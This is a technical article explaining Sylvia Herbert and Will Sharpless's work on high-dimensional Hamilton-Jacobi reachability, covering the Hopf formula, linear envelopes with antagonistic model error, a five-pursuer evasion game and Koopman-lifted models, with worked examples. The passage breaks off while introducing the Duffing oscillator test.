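# Sylvia Herbert and Will Sharpless on high-dimensional reachability: the Hopf formula, Koopman models and linear envelopes

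## Why do exact safety calculations fail for systems with many variables, and how does the Hopf formula help?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a method in control theory, computes the states from which a machine can reach a goal or can no longer avoid a failure. A state is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as an aircraft's position, heading and speed. Two inputs change the state: a control, which the designer chooses, and a disturbance, such as wind or another vehicle's steering, whose limits are all the designer knows. The method treats the two inputs as opponents in a game, so its answer holds for every disturbance within those limits. Engineers have used it for aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and quadrotor control, but the standard computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state.

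Sylvia Herbert and Will Sharpless, of the University of California San Diego, worked on this weakness in four papers between 2023 and 2025, three of them with the mathematician Yat Tin Chow of the University of California Riverside. The first (2023) used Koopman models, which add variables to make a nonlinear system nearly linear. Two papers in 2024 introduced conservative linear envelopes and then combined them with added variables, and the last (2024–25) used linear solutions to train neural networks. All four rely on the Hopf formula, which allows games with linear dynamics to be solved with far less computation than games in general.

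### The game and its value

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial that Herbert co-wrote, uses two aircraft as its example. The target is the set of states in which they are less than five miles apart, the minimum separation that the US aviation regulator allows. One aircraft's steering is the control and the other's is the disturbance, with the pessimistic assumption that the second pilot steers towards a collision. This is an avoid game, in which the control is chosen to keep the state out of the target. In a reach game, the target is desirable, so the control is chosen to bring the state into it and the disturbance to keep the state out.

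In both games the dynamics have the form dx/dt = f(x, u, d, t), where x is the state, u the control and d the disturbance. The designer describes the target by a function J that is negative inside it, zero on its edge and positive outside; the signed distance to the edge will do. The outcome of a play that ends at time T is then the number J(x(T)). In the reach game the control minimizes this number and the disturbance maximizes it. The value function V(x, t) is the outcome under best play from state x at time t:

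V(x, t) = sup over d, inf over u, of J(x(T)).

The supremum runs over strategies that let the disturbance respond to the control's past and current actions but not its future ones. As Bansal and colleagues explain, this gives the disturbance a slight advantage in information. A guarantee has to cover the wind that is worst for the pilot's chosen steering, even though real wind does not react to a pilot.

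The sign of V determines which states belong to the backward reachable set. In the reach game, the set contains the states with a negative value, from which the control can force arrival in the target at time T. In the avoid game, it contains the states with a value of zero or less, from which the control cannot prevent arrival. A backward reachable tube covers arrival at any time up to T. Safety problems usually call for the tube because the system must avoid collisions throughout the period, not only at time T.

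The value function also supplies a controller. Its gradient ∇V lists how fast the value changes with each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which the value changes along the motion. In a reach game, the best control at each instant is the u that makes this rate smallest, assuming the worst disturbance d for that u.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

The same rate appears in the equation that V satisfies:

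∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V, t) = 0, with V(x, T) = J(x),

where the Hamiltonian of the reach game is

H(x, p, t) = min over u, max over d, of p · f(x, u, d, t).

The letter p stands for a possible gradient. According to the equation, the value stays constant along the trajectory when both players play optimally, because the change due to the state's motion cancels the change due to the passage of time. In the avoid game, the minimum and maximum swap places.

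Value functions usually have creases, where the best move switches direction and no gradient exists. The equation cannot hold in the ordinary sense at a crease, and if it only has to hold elsewhere, it has too many solutions. Suppose a point moves at speed 1 in the interval from −1 to 1, and let W be the least time it needs to reach an end. Then |dW/dx| = 1 wherever the derivative exists. The right answer, 1 − |x|, satisfies this, but so does any zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 that is zero at both ends. A viscosity solution must also pass a test at its creases. In this example only upward-pointing creases pass, which leaves 1 − |x| as the only solution. Souganidis (1983), in *Approximation Schemes for Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, credits Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions with establishing this as the correct notion of a generalized solution. Evans and Souganidis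 proved in 1984 that the value function of a differential game is the viscosity solution of its Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Mitchell and Tomlin (2002), in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*, used this result in a numerical tool that computes reachable sets as the states where the viscosity solution is zero or less.

### What a grid costs

The standard tools lay a grid over the state space, store V at every grid point, and step backward from time T, estimating ∇V at each point from its neighbours. With 100 points per variable and eight bytes per value, storing V at a single time takes 8 megabytes for three variables (10^6 points), 8 terabytes for six (10^12 points) and 800 million terabytes for ten (10^20 points). Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality in 1957. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert,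 2024) puts the practical record for grid methods at six dimensions, though they can handle more when the system splits into weakly connected parts.

Better hardware has made exact calculations faster below that limit. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver that runs on a single workstation graphics card and recomputes a whole backward reachable tube while a robot runs. It solves a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on a grid of 51 points per variable, and a four-variable one in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable. Until recently, such tubes took minutes to hours to compute and had to be prepared in advance, which made them useless once the wind or the road surface differed from the forecast. The speed matters for one use Weekly and Bayen have in mind, a filter that would check every action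 of a learned driving or robot policy and override the unsafe ones.

The exponential growth remains, as Weekly and Bayen acknowledge: "we only move the constants." Refining the four-variable grid from 31 to 51 points per variable multiplies the number of cells by seven and the time by more than thirteen, to 0.22 seconds. The time grows faster than the number of cells because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. At 51 points per variable and four bytes per value, one copy of a six-variable value function would take up 70 gigabytes, but their card holds 20. A ten-variable one would take up about 480,000 terabytes.

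### The Hopf formula

The Hopf formula avoids the grid by turning the differential equation into an optimization problem at a single state and time. It applies when the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state. Let s be the time remaining and φ(x, s) the value with s seconds to go. Because this clock runs backward, the Hamiltonian changes sign and becomes H(p, s) = max over u, min over d, of −p · f. The formula reads

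φ(x, s) = −min over p of { J⋆(p) + ∫₀ˢ H(p, r) dr − x · p }.

The convex conjugate of J is J⋆(p) = sup over x of { p · x − J(x) }. Geometrically, J⋆(p) is how far the plane p · x must drop to lie on or below the graph of J. The lowered plane, p · x − J⋆(p), is the highest plane of slope p that does so. A convex J is the upper envelope of these planes, meaning that the highest plane at each x gives the value of J there.

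At s = 0, the Hopf formula is that reconstruction. As s grows, the plane of slope p sinks by H(p, s) per second, or rises if H is negative. Each moving plane solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on its own, since its gradient is p everywhere. The formula moves every plane separately and then takes the highest one at the state of interest. The slope of that plane, the minimizing p, is the gradient of the value wherever the gradient exists, so the same calculation also gives the best control.

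Take a single variable with dx/dt = u + d, |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 1/2, and let the control try to bring x into the target |x| ≤ 1/4 after one second. A suitable target function is J(x) = |x| − 1/4. Its graph is a V with slopes −1 and 1, so no plane steeper than 1 fits below it, and every other slope needs the same drop. Hence J⋆(p) = 1/4 for |p| ≤ 1 and is infinite otherwise. The control contributes |p| to the Hamiltonian and the disturbance takes away |p|/2, which leaves

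H(p) = |p|/2.

Putting both into the formula gives

φ(x, 1) = max over |p| ≤ 1 of { xp − |p|/2 } − 1/4.

If |x| ≤ 1/2, the best choice is p = 0 and the value is −1/4. If |x| > 1/2, the best p is the sign of x and the value is |x| − 3/4. The reach set is where the value is zero or less, which is exactly |x| ≤ 3/4. This makes sense because the control can move the state 1/2 per second faster than the disturbance can push it back, so in one second it can bring in any state up to 1/2 beyond the target's edge. From x = 0.7, with the control at −1 and the disturbance at +1/2, the state ends at 0.2, inside the target. From 0.8, it ends at 0.3, outside it.

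The gradient also gives the controller. For |x| > 1/2, the gradient is the sign of x, and the control should push towards zero at full strength. For |x| < 1/2, the gradient is zero, so the control has time to spare and no choice at that instant makes the outcome worse.

The same system also shows how the set differs from the tube. If the control acts to keep the state out of the target, the value with s seconds left is |x| + s/2 − 1/4, which is positive everywhere at s = 1. No state is forced to be in the target after exactly one second, because the control can always push it out by then. The tube still contains every state with |x| ≤ 1/4, since those states start in the target.

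### From one variable to thousands

Most linear systems have a Hamiltonian that does depend on the state. In dx/dt = Ax + B₁u + B₂d the term Ax carries the state along even when both inputs are zero. A change of coordinates removes it. Let z = Φ(t)x, where the matrix Φ satisfies dΦ/dt = −ΦA and equals the identity at time T. Differentiating z produces −ΦAx from the first factor and +ΦAx from the second. These cancel, leaving

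dz/dt = Φ(t)(B₁u + B₂d).

The new coordinate z is the state the system would reach at time T if both inputs stayed at zero from now on. For a cart with position q and velocity v, pushed by a force, z consists of q + (T − t)v and v. Since z already accounts for the cart's drift, only the inputs can change it. At time T, z and x coincide, so the target keeps its shape. Darbon and Osher (2016), in *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, describe this change of variables for control problems without an opponent, and Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024), in *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, use it for games. The drawback is that the Hamiltonian varies with time. For the cart, with the force limits of the example above, it is |s p₁ + p₂|/2 with s seconds left.

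The Hopf formula gives the value at one state without using the value at any other. A grid method estimates the gradient from neighbouring states, so it has to compute values across the whole grid to find the value at one state. For each state, the formula requires one search over a vector p with as many entries as the state has variables. A controller can run this search for the machine's current state, and a cluster can run it for a million states at once with no communication between the searches. Mapping the entire reachable set still takes a great many points and remains infeasible in ten dimensions, but a controller seldom needs the whole set.

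Hopf conjectured the formula in 1965, long before it was put to use. Bardi and Evans (1984) and Lions and Rochet (1986) proved that it gives the viscosity solution for Hamiltonians that depend on p alone, and Rublev extended it to time-varying Hamiltonians in 2000. Darbon and Osher later noticed that the resulting optimization problems resemble those of compressed sensing, a field of signal processing with very fast algorithms. They reported that each evaluation took between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ seconds on a laptop.

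Before working with Herbert and Sharpless, Chow extended the approach to games with Jérôme Darbon, Stanley Osher and Wotao Yin. The largest computations come from that period. In *Algorithm for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Non-convex Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, they computed distances from points inside an ellipsoid to its surface in up to 4,096 dimensions. The average time per point rose from 0.7 microseconds in two dimensions to 139 microseconds in 4,096, on a single 1.7 GHz processor. Their game example, in which the two players push on separate halves of the variables, went up to 1,024 dimensions at 36 microseconds per point.

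These are about the easiest linear systems to solve. Only the inputs change the state, no variable influences another, and all but one of the ellipsoid's axes have the same length. A system with coupled variables also requires computing Φ and integrating the Hamiltonian over time. That work grows polynomially with the number of variables, so the method still avoids the curse of dimensionality, but the figure of 4,096 comes from a favourable case.

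### When the formula gives the game's value

Linear dynamics make the Hamiltonian H independent of the state, and a convex target allows a convex J, which the reconstruction from planes requires. If the target is made of several convex pieces, it is sometimes possible to solve for each piece separately and take the minimum. The remaining condition concerns the balance between the players. When H varies with time, the formula gives the minimax solution. Sharpless and colleagues note that this solution is guaranteed to equal the viscosity solution, and hence the value of the game, if H is convex in p throughout or concave in p throughout.

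For a linear reach game, H is the most that the control can achieve against slope p minus the most that the disturbance can. If H is convex, Sharpless and colleagues say that the control has more authority than the disturbance. With one variable, this just means that the control has a higher limit, as in H = |p| − |p|/2. With several variables, H can fail to be convex even when the control is stronger in every direction. For example, suppose the control's possible pushes form a circle in a plane and the disturbance's form a square inside it. The corners of the square leave concave creases in H. If control and disturbance act on different variables, as in Chow's 1,024-dimensional game, H is neither convex nor concave. That game's Hamiltonian does not change with time, and in that case the formula needs only a convex J and a continuous H.

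The formula can fail if we change the one-variable example so that the game lasts two seconds and the limits swap halfway. The control is then the stronger player in the first second, and the disturbance is stronger in the second. The Hamiltonian is |p|/2 for the first second and −|p|/2 for the next, so its integral is zero. The formula returns |x| − 1/4, which would make every state with |x| < 1/4 a winning one. But the control can do no better than bring x to zero by half-time, after which the disturbance drives it out to 1/2. The true value is therefore never below 1/4, and the reach set is empty. The formula gives the wrong answer because integrating over both seconds ignores their order. Chow, Darbon and colleagues (2017) describe the general requirement in *Algorithm for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for State-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi equations*. A minimax solution agrees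 with the viscosity solution only if solving for one stretch of time, and then continuing from the result, gives the same answer as solving for both stretches together.

The Hopf value is never higher than the true value. In a reach game, a value that is too low is dangerous because states that will fail are counted as successful. In an avoid game, it only adds states to the set that the control should stay away from, which makes the result more cautious. Reach games therefore need the convexity check, but the formula can still be used for avoid games when the Hamiltonian fails it.

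Convexity also makes the search easier. If H is convex, the whole expression to be minimized is convex too, and a search that stops has found the minimum. If H is not convex, the search can stop at a local minimum, which again gives a value that is too low. Chow and colleagues found four local minima close together in one of their distance problems. In most of their other examples, they expected from the plots that the algorithm would seldom get stuck.

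Nonlinear dynamics are the harder obstacle, because no general change of coordinates removes the state from the Hamiltonian. In 2017, Chow and colleagues conjectured a Hopf-type formula for that case. It still involves searching over a single vector, but each candidate requires integrating a pair of differential equations along a curve. The conjecture covers sufficiently short times, it has been proved for restricted classes of problems, and the search needs several random starts because it is no longer convex. Work on grid-free methods continues, and Park and Osher's *Scalable Fixed-Point Framework for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2025) tested one on problems in up to 100 dimensions, including control problems. Engineers had already been replacing the nonlinear system with a linear approximation and applying the ordinary Hopf formula. This often worked, but nobody had shown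 that a state that is safe in the linear game is also safe in the real system. Sharpless and colleagues set out to close this gap by treating the approximation error as an additional opponent.

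## How can a linear model give a guarantee about a nonlinear system?

*Time-Optimal Collaborative Guidance Using the Generalized Hopf Formula* (Kirchner, Mar and colleagues, 2017) uses a linear model to steer two pursuing vehicles towards an evader. The true equations contain the sine and cosine of the relative heading. The linear model keeps only each pursuer's position and velocity relative to the evader, and each vehicle steers by accelerating sideways. With two pursuers, the model has eight variables, too many to solve on a grid, but the Hopf formula produced steering commands in 40 to 83 milliseconds. In a simulated tail chase, the pursuers came within 0.88 metres of the evader, inside the capture radius of 3 metres.

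In a head-on approach, the model was so inaccurate for part of the flight that the target appeared to be out of reach, and the simulation used an older guidance rule until the target appeared reachable. The pursuers still caught the evader, but an inaccurate model can just as well make an unreachable target appear reachable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested raising the evader's acceleration limit in the model to allow for the error, but did not say how much would be enough.

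In *Iterative Method using the Generalized Hopf Formula*, Lee and Tomlin (2019) linearized the system around a trial policy, corrected for the error and repeated the process. According to Sharpless and colleagues, the iterations converge to a safer policy, but one that may still fail against the worst disturbance.

A small change to the one-variable example shows the danger. Let the true dynamics be

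dx/dt = 0.2 sin x + u + d,

with the same limits as before, |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 1/2, and the same target, |x| ≤ 1/4, after one second. The new term pushes the state away from zero. An engineer who drops it and keeps the linear model u + d gets the old answer, a reach set of |x| ≤ 0.75. The true reach set is only about |x| ≤ 0.66. From x = 0.7 the linear model ends at 0.2, inside the target, but the real system ends at about 0.3, outside it.

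### The error as an opponent

Sharpless, Chow and Herbert treat the model error as "antagonistic error", chosen by an additional player who works against the control. If the control can win the linear game against both the disturbance and this player, it can also win the nonlinear game.

The extra player needs a limit, and over the whole state space the difference between a nonlinear system f and a linear model ℓ may have none. But the error only matters on the way to the target. The feasible tube contains every state on a trajectory that some control and some disturbance, acting together, could bring into the target by time T. It is bounded under mild conditions on f, so the largest error on it is finite:

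δ* = max ‖f(x, u, d, t) − ℓ(x, u, d, t)‖,

where the maximum covers all states in the tube and all allowed inputs and times.

In the example, the control and disturbance can together move the state at 1.5 per second, minus the drift, so the tube is about |x| ≤ 1.6. The error is 0.2 sin x, which reaches 0.2 within that range, so δ* = 0.2.

Existing set-propagation tools can compute the tube for systems with more than a hundred variables. They carry a simple shape, such as a polytope, through the dynamics in short time steps, and enlarge it at each step so that no possible trajectory escapes. The result is usually larger than the true tube, which reduces accuracy but not safety, because a larger tube can only raise δ*.

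But they cannot replace the game, because they show only that the inputs could bring the state into the target, not which player can force the outcome, so they give the same set for reach and avoid games. In the example, a state of 1.5 lies in the tube, yet the control cannot force it into the target in a reach game and can easily keep it out in an avoid game.

With δ* known, the game to solve is

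dx/dt = ℓ(x, u, d, t) + ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ δ*.

This system is linear, so the Hopf formula applies if its convexity conditions hold. In the example, the control can push at 1 and its opponents at a combined 1/2 + 0.2 = 0.7. This reduces the Hamiltonian from 0.5|p| to 0.3|p|, and the computed reach set, called the linear envelope, is |x| ≤ 0.55. The envelope leaves out some states between 0.55 and 0.66 from which the control could win, but it contains none from which the control would lose.

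### Why the envelope is conservative

The main theorem of Sharpless and colleagues compares the value V of the true game with the value V_δ of the linear game with antagonistic error. Suppose the tube contains every true trajectory that ends with J ≤ c̄. Then for any level c ≤ c̄,

- in a reach game, V_δ(x, t) ≤ c implies V(x, t) ≤ c;
- in an avoid game, V_δ(x, t) ≥ c implies V(x, t) ≥ c.

The computed reach set therefore lies inside the true one, and the computed avoid set contains the true one. The theorem also guarantees that a controller that steers by the gradient of V_δ succeeds in the real system from any state that the linear game certifies.

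The proof for avoid games rests on one particular strategy for the error player. Suppose the disturbance can force the real system into the target. In the linear game, let the error player always add

ε = f(x, u, d, t) − ℓ(x, u, d, t).

The model plus this error equals f, so the state follows the true trajectory. That trajectory ends in the target, so it lies in the tube and ε never exceeds δ*. The strategy also uses no knowledge of future inputs. The control's opponents can therefore force the linear system into the target too, so the computed avoid set contains every state in the true avoid set.

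Reach games need one more step, because a true trajectory that misses the target may leave the tube, where the error can exceed δ*. The error player uses the same rule but shortens ε to length δ* whenever it would be longer. If the control can win the linear game, it can win against this rule, so some trajectory ends in the target. Traced backward from its end, this trajectory matches the true motion as long as it stays in the tube, because the rule never shortens ε there. A true trajectory into the target never leaves the tube, so the whole path is one the real system would follow with the same inputs.

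### Finding and reducing the error bound

A Taylor series gives both a linear model and a bound on its error. The designer picks a reference trajectory x̃(t), for example the path with both inputs at zero, and takes the first derivatives of f along it. The remaining error in equation i satisfies

|εᵢ| ≤ ½ ‖Gᵢ‖ ‖x − x̃‖²,

where Gᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the state. For a guarantee, both factors must take their largest values on the tube. Sharpless and colleagues put the computing time at milliseconds when the tube is a convex polytope. They also consider estimating the largest error from samples, but point out that the guarantee would then become probabilistic.

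The Taylor bound can be loose. In the example, the Taylor model around zero is 0.2x + u + d. Its largest error on the tube is 0.12, but the formula gives 0.26, which is worse than the 0.2 for the cruder model that ignores the drift. If the function is simple enough, maximizing the error directly can give a tighter bound.

Letting the error bound change with time also brings the envelope closer to the true limit. A trajectory that will hit the target must be close to it near the end, so the tube narrows and the error shrinks with it. The Hopf formula allows the bound to depend on time, though not on the state. In the example, the time-varying bound widens the envelope from 0.55 to 0.60. Combining it with the Taylor model's exact error gives 0.62, against a true limit of 0.66.

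Smaller tubes also help. For a single starting state, only the states that the system can reach from it matter, which often removes much of the tube. Sharpless and colleagues also propose computing the tube with the control switched off. This is sound in an avoid game because a disturbance that can force a capture against every control can also force one against a control that does nothing. The smaller tube therefore contains every state that the proof needs.

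For reach games, the same claim is false in general. In the one-variable example without the disturbance, only states with |x| ≤ 0.25 can lead to the target when the control is also switched off, and the error on those states is at most 0.05. The linear game with this error bound gives a reach set of |x| ≤ 1.20, but the true reach set ends at about 1.13. The winning trajectories start well outside |x| ≤ 0.25, where the error is larger than 0.05.

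One can also solve the game with several linear models and combine the answers. In a reach game, a state is winning if it lies in at least one model's reach set, so the union of the reach sets is valid. In an avoid game, a state is safe if it lies outside at least one model's avoid set, so the intersection of the avoid sets is valid. The models are independent, so a computer can solve the game for all of them in parallel.

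Dividing the target similarly reduces the error, because each piece has a smaller tube. In a reach game, reaching one piece is enough, so the union of the results is again valid. Avoid games are harder because the control might avoid each piece separately but not all of them at once. Sharpless and colleagues therefore require the pieces to overlap enough that, whenever a state could end in either of two pieces, everything it can reach at time T lies within a single piece.

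They tested these ideas on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂,
dx₂/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁ + u + d.

The input limits are again 1 and 1/2, and the target is a disc of radius 1/4 around the point (0, 1). The system has only two variables, so Sharpless and colleagues could compute the true sets on a grid and plot the envelopes against them at horizons of 0.13, 0.26 and 0.39 seconds. The basic envelope lies inside the true reach set and around the true avoid set, and follows their shape much more closely than the feasible set does. A time-varying error tightens the envelope, and they found that divided targets came closest to the true solution. Their reach plots for several models and for divided targets also use the tube without control, so the support for those results is the comparison with the grid, not a proven bound.

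### When the error is too large

With a large error, the guarantee still holds, but the envelope can become too small to be useful. In the one-variable example, an error bound of 0.5 cancels the control's advantage and shrinks the envelope to the target itself. At 0.75, the envelope vanishes. Long horizons cause the same problem because the tube grows with time, and the Taylor bound grows with the square of the distance from the reference trajectory. The controller also performs worse because it has to handle every system that differs from the model by up to δ*, most of which do not exist.

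In reach games the error can also invalidate the Hopf formula. The error player reduces the control's authority, which subtracts a term from the Hamiltonian and may make it nonconvex. The formula can then classify losing states as winning. The Van der Pol oscillator's first equation is already linear, so the error enters only the second, where the control acts, and an error bound of at most 1/2 is enough to keep the Hamiltonian convex.

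Convexity is harder to get for most vehicles. A car's driver can change its heading directly, but its position only through the heading. Suppose the position equations contain some error, and take a slope p that involves position alone. In the last instant before T, the control contributes nothing along p but the error player still does, so the Hamiltonian is negative at both p and −p. A convex function that is negative at both points must also be negative at 0, but the Hamiltonian is zero there, so it is not convex, however small the error is.

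An avoid game does not have this weakness. Its error player strengthens the side that already has to be stronger, so a convex Hamiltonian stays convex. If the Hamiltonian was not convex to begin with, the Hopf value is still conservative. This is why Sharpless and colleagues chose an avoid game for their large demonstration.

### One evader and five pursuers

The players are six Dubins cars, a simple vehicle model with constant speed and a limited turning rate. Each pursuer has a position (x, y) and a heading θ relative to the evader, which makes 15 variables in total. For pursuer i the equations are

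dxᵢ/dt = −v_a + v_b cos θᵢ + a yᵢ,
dyᵢ/dt = v_b sin θᵢ − a xᵢ,
dθᵢ/dt = bᵢ − a,

where v_a and v_b are the speeds of the evader and the pursuers, a is the evader's turning rate and bᵢ the pursuer's. Since a appears in all five sets of equations, the system does not split into five independent ones.

All cars move at speed 3. The pursuers start at the corners of a regular pentagon, 3 units from the evader and facing it, and capture it if they come within half a unit. The evader has to avoid capture for one second. Set propagation alone cannot show whether it can, because from 0.3 seconds onward the pursuers' feasible sets cover the evader's position. The linear game with antagonistic error gave a positive value at every time up to one second. Sharpless and colleagues computed the value and the evasive policy in 0.15 seconds, and evaluating the policy during the game took less than a millisecond.

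They then simulated the policy against pursuers that used model predictive control, a common method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The evader escaped, which shows that the policy works in one game, from one starting position and against one kind of opponent. A guarantee against all pursuers has to come from the theorem.

The product a·yᵢ is linear in the state, so it contributes nothing to the second derivatives in the Taylor formula above. But a linear model replaces it with a·ỹᵢ, where ỹᵢ is the reference value, leaving an error of a(yᵢ − ỹᵢ). A complete error bound has to include this error and the corresponding one from a·xᵢ.

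### Can the evader dodge all five at once?

The way the calculation combines the pursuers is a more serious difficulty. Capture by any of the five pursuers ends the game, so the target is a union of five sets and is not convex. Sharpless and colleagues therefore compute a separate value for capture by each pursuer and take the smallest as the value of the whole game.

For this step they cite Darbon and Osher, who describe it for control problems without an opponent. If every player wants a low value, it makes no difference whether they choose the pursuer or the steering first. But the evader wants a high value, and then the order matters:

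max over a of (min over i of Jᵢ) ≤ min over i of (max over a of Jᵢ).

On the left, the evader must use one manoeuvre against all pursuers, while on the right it can use a different one against each. The smallest of the separate values can therefore be too high, which is the unsafe direction of error for an evader.

A game on a straight road shows how this can go badly wrong. The evader has a top speed of 1. Two pursuers, each with a top speed of 2, start 1.8 units to its left and right. A pursuer captures the evader if it is within half a unit after one second. Against the left pursuer alone, the evader runs right and finishes 0.8 units ahead, so the value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. By symmetry, the value against the right pursuer is also 0.3, and the smaller of the two would mean that the evader escapes. But the evader must finish between −1 and 1, where the left pursuer can reach any point up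 to 0.2 and the right pursuer any point from −0.2 onward. At least one of them can therefore always reach the evader's final position, which makes the true value 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

Kirchner and colleagues had already stated the condition for taking the minimum. It is exact if the Hamiltonian is convex, and otherwise gives only an upper bound on the value. They were steering the pursuers, for whom an upper bound is safe. They also assumed that the Hamiltonian is convex whenever the pursuers have the higher acceleration limit, but with two pursuers this is not enough. On the road the Hamiltonian is

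2|p₁| + 2|p₂| − |p₁ + p₂|,

which has a concave crease along p₁ = −p₂ even though the pursuers are twice as fast.

The linear-envelope paper does not close this gap. Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge that the Hamiltonian of their game may not be convex, and rely on the Hopf formula giving a lower bound in avoid games. That guarantee covers each of the five values but not their minimum. In the road example, the formula gives both separate values exactly, but the conclusion is still wrong. Their condition for divided targets does not help either, because it fails at the states that are the reason for solving the game, where either of two pursuers could make the capture but the evader could also escape both.

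The same problem arises with time. If the value is positive at every moment up to one second, the evader can avoid capture at any one of those moments, but possibly with a different manoeuvre for each. To survive the whole second, it needs a single manoeuvre that works throughout. This is the difference between a reachable set and a reachable tube, and Sharpless and colleagues list tubes as future work.

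Fixing the evader's computed policy and then checking it could close both gaps for a particular starting position. Only the pursuers would then have choices, so it would be valid to examine each pursuer and each moment separately. A set-propagation tool could do this with the original nonlinear equations. If its enlarged sets showed no pursuer within capture range at any time, that would prove the evader escapes.

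## Can extra variables make a linear model accurate enough?

The linear envelope shrinks as the model error grows, so a more accurate linear model gives a more useful guarantee. A Taylor model is accurate only near its reference trajectory. Lifting is a way to get accuracy over a wider region. The designer adds functions of the state as extra variables and looks for a linear model of the enlarged system.

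### A system that becomes exactly linear

The usual example is the slow-manifold system,

dx₁/dt = a x₁,
dx₂/dt = b(x₂ − x₁²).

With a = −0.05 and b = −1, x₁ decays slowly while x₂ quickly approaches a parabola. The only nonlinear term is x₁², so let y = x₁² be a third variable. Its rate of change is 2x₁ · a x₁ = 2a y, which gives

dx₁/dt = a x₁,
dx₂/dt = b x₂ − b y,
dy/dt = 2a y.

These equations are linear and describe the original system exactly. The state (2, 1) becomes the lifted state (2, 1, 4). All lifted states lie on the curved surface y = x₁² in three-dimensional space, and a trajectory that starts on the surface stays on it.

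This idea goes back to 1931, when Bernard Koopman described a system through functions of its state. The Koopman operator takes such a function g and returns the function whose value at x is the value g will have one time step later if the system starts at x. The operator is linear even if the system is not, because the later value of g + h is the later value of g plus the later value of h. But it usually acts on infinitely many functions. In the slow-manifold system, x₁, x₂ and x₁² happen to be enough. If the first equation were dx₁/dt = x₁², the rate of change of x₁² would be 2x₁³, that of x₁³ would be 3x₁⁴, and no finite list of powers would be enough.

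A control also breaks the linearity. If u acts on x₁, so that dx₁/dt = a x₁ + u, then

dy/dt = 2a y + 2x₁u.

The last term multiplies the control by a state variable. *When Koopman Meets Hamilton and Jacobi* (Vaidya, 2025) describes such products as one of the fundamental challenges in using Koopman theory for control. The designer can replace x₁ in this term with a fixed value, but then the model is again accurate only near that value. Suppose the fixed value is zero, the state starts at x₁ = 0, and the control is held at 1/2 for one second. In the real system, x₁ rises to about 0.49 and y to 0.24. In the model, y stays at zero, so the state ends off the surface, at a point that corresponds to no real state.

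### Fitting a lifted model to data

Few systems have a known exact lift. Designers usually pick a family of functions, such as polynomials, and fit the linear model to data. Let Ψ(x) be the list of original and added variables. For each recorded state x, control u, disturbance d and next state x⁺, the fit compares Ψ(x⁺) with the model's prediction, and least squares finds the matrices K, L₁ and L₂ that minimize the sum of

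‖Ψ(x⁺) − KΨ(x) − L₁u − L₂d‖².

The number of variables can grow quickly. Using all monomials up to degree four, including the constant, turns a system of two variables into one of 15, and a system of ten into one of 1,001. A good fit also ensures only that the average error over the data is small, without limiting the largest error.

### From a lifted model to a controller

Sharpless, Shinde and colleagues (2023), in *Koopman-Hopf Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Control*, solve the game for such a model with the Hopf formula, which requires a target in the lifted space. Lifting every point of the original target gives a curved patch of the surface, which is usually not convex and misses trajectories of the linear model that end just off the surface. They therefore include every point in the lifted space whose original coordinates lie in the target, whatever its other coordinates. For a disc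 in the slow-manifold system, this gives an infinitely long cylinder, which is convex. In the computation they replace it with a long ellipsoid.

The next step is to check that the Hamiltonian is convex. If ellipsoids with matrices Q_u and Q_d limit the two inputs, Sharpless and colleagues require that

L₁Q_uL₁ᵀ − L₂Q_dL₂ᵀ

has no negative eigenvalues. This means that the set of pushes available to the control in the lifted space contains the disturbance's set. The fit can upset this balance because it chooses L₁ and L₂ separately. When the disturbance acts only through the control channels, the designer can avoid this by requiring L₁ = L₂.

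The control's set must contain the disturbance's, but that isn't sufficient. If the control's set is a circle and the disturbance's is a square inside it, the Hamiltonian still has concave creases. The test is reliable when the disturbance's set is a scaled-down copy of the control's.

To find the value at a state x, the algorithm lifts x, removes the drift by the usual change of coordinates, and searches for a vector p with one entry per lifted variable. When the algorithm solves for many states in sequence, it can start each search from the answer at a neighbouring state, which made convergence ten or more times faster in high-dimensional problems. The controller searches for the shortest horizon at which the target is reachable, applies the best control for that horizon, and repeats the calculation at the next state.

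The software for this is *HopfReachability.jl*, an open-source Julia toolbox by Sharpless, Chow and Herbert. It computes values, reachable sets and controls, and includes routines for conservative linearization. Sharpless, Chow and Herbert warn in the documentation that the formula alone does not cover nonlinear systems. They also write that a nonconvex Hamiltonian makes the search harder but leaves the formula correct. This last claim can fail for Hamiltonians that change with time, as the earlier example with swapped input limits shows.

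### Accuracy against a Taylor model

Sharpless and colleagues first tested the method on the slow-manifold system with a control of up to 0.5 and a disturbance of up to 0.25 on both variables. The target was a disc of radius 1 around (0, 1.25). They used the exact lift, with x₁ fixed at zero in the input term, and compared the reach sets with a grid solution at five horizons between 0.2 and 2 seconds. They scored each comparison by dividing the area the two sets share by the area they cover together. The lifted model averaged 0.94, and a Taylor model around the target's centre averaged 0.71.

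The improvement came mainly from missing fewer winning states, which fell from 17.1% of the grid points with the Taylor model to 2.3% with the lifted one. Losing states wrongly counted as winning rose slightly, from 0.8% to 1.2%. A much smaller lifted target eliminated these errors but reduced the overlap to 0.17. The lifted calculation took 33 milliseconds per state, ten times as long as the Taylor one.

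The second test was the Duffing oscillator,

dx₁/dt = x₂,
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₁³ − 0.1x₂ + u,

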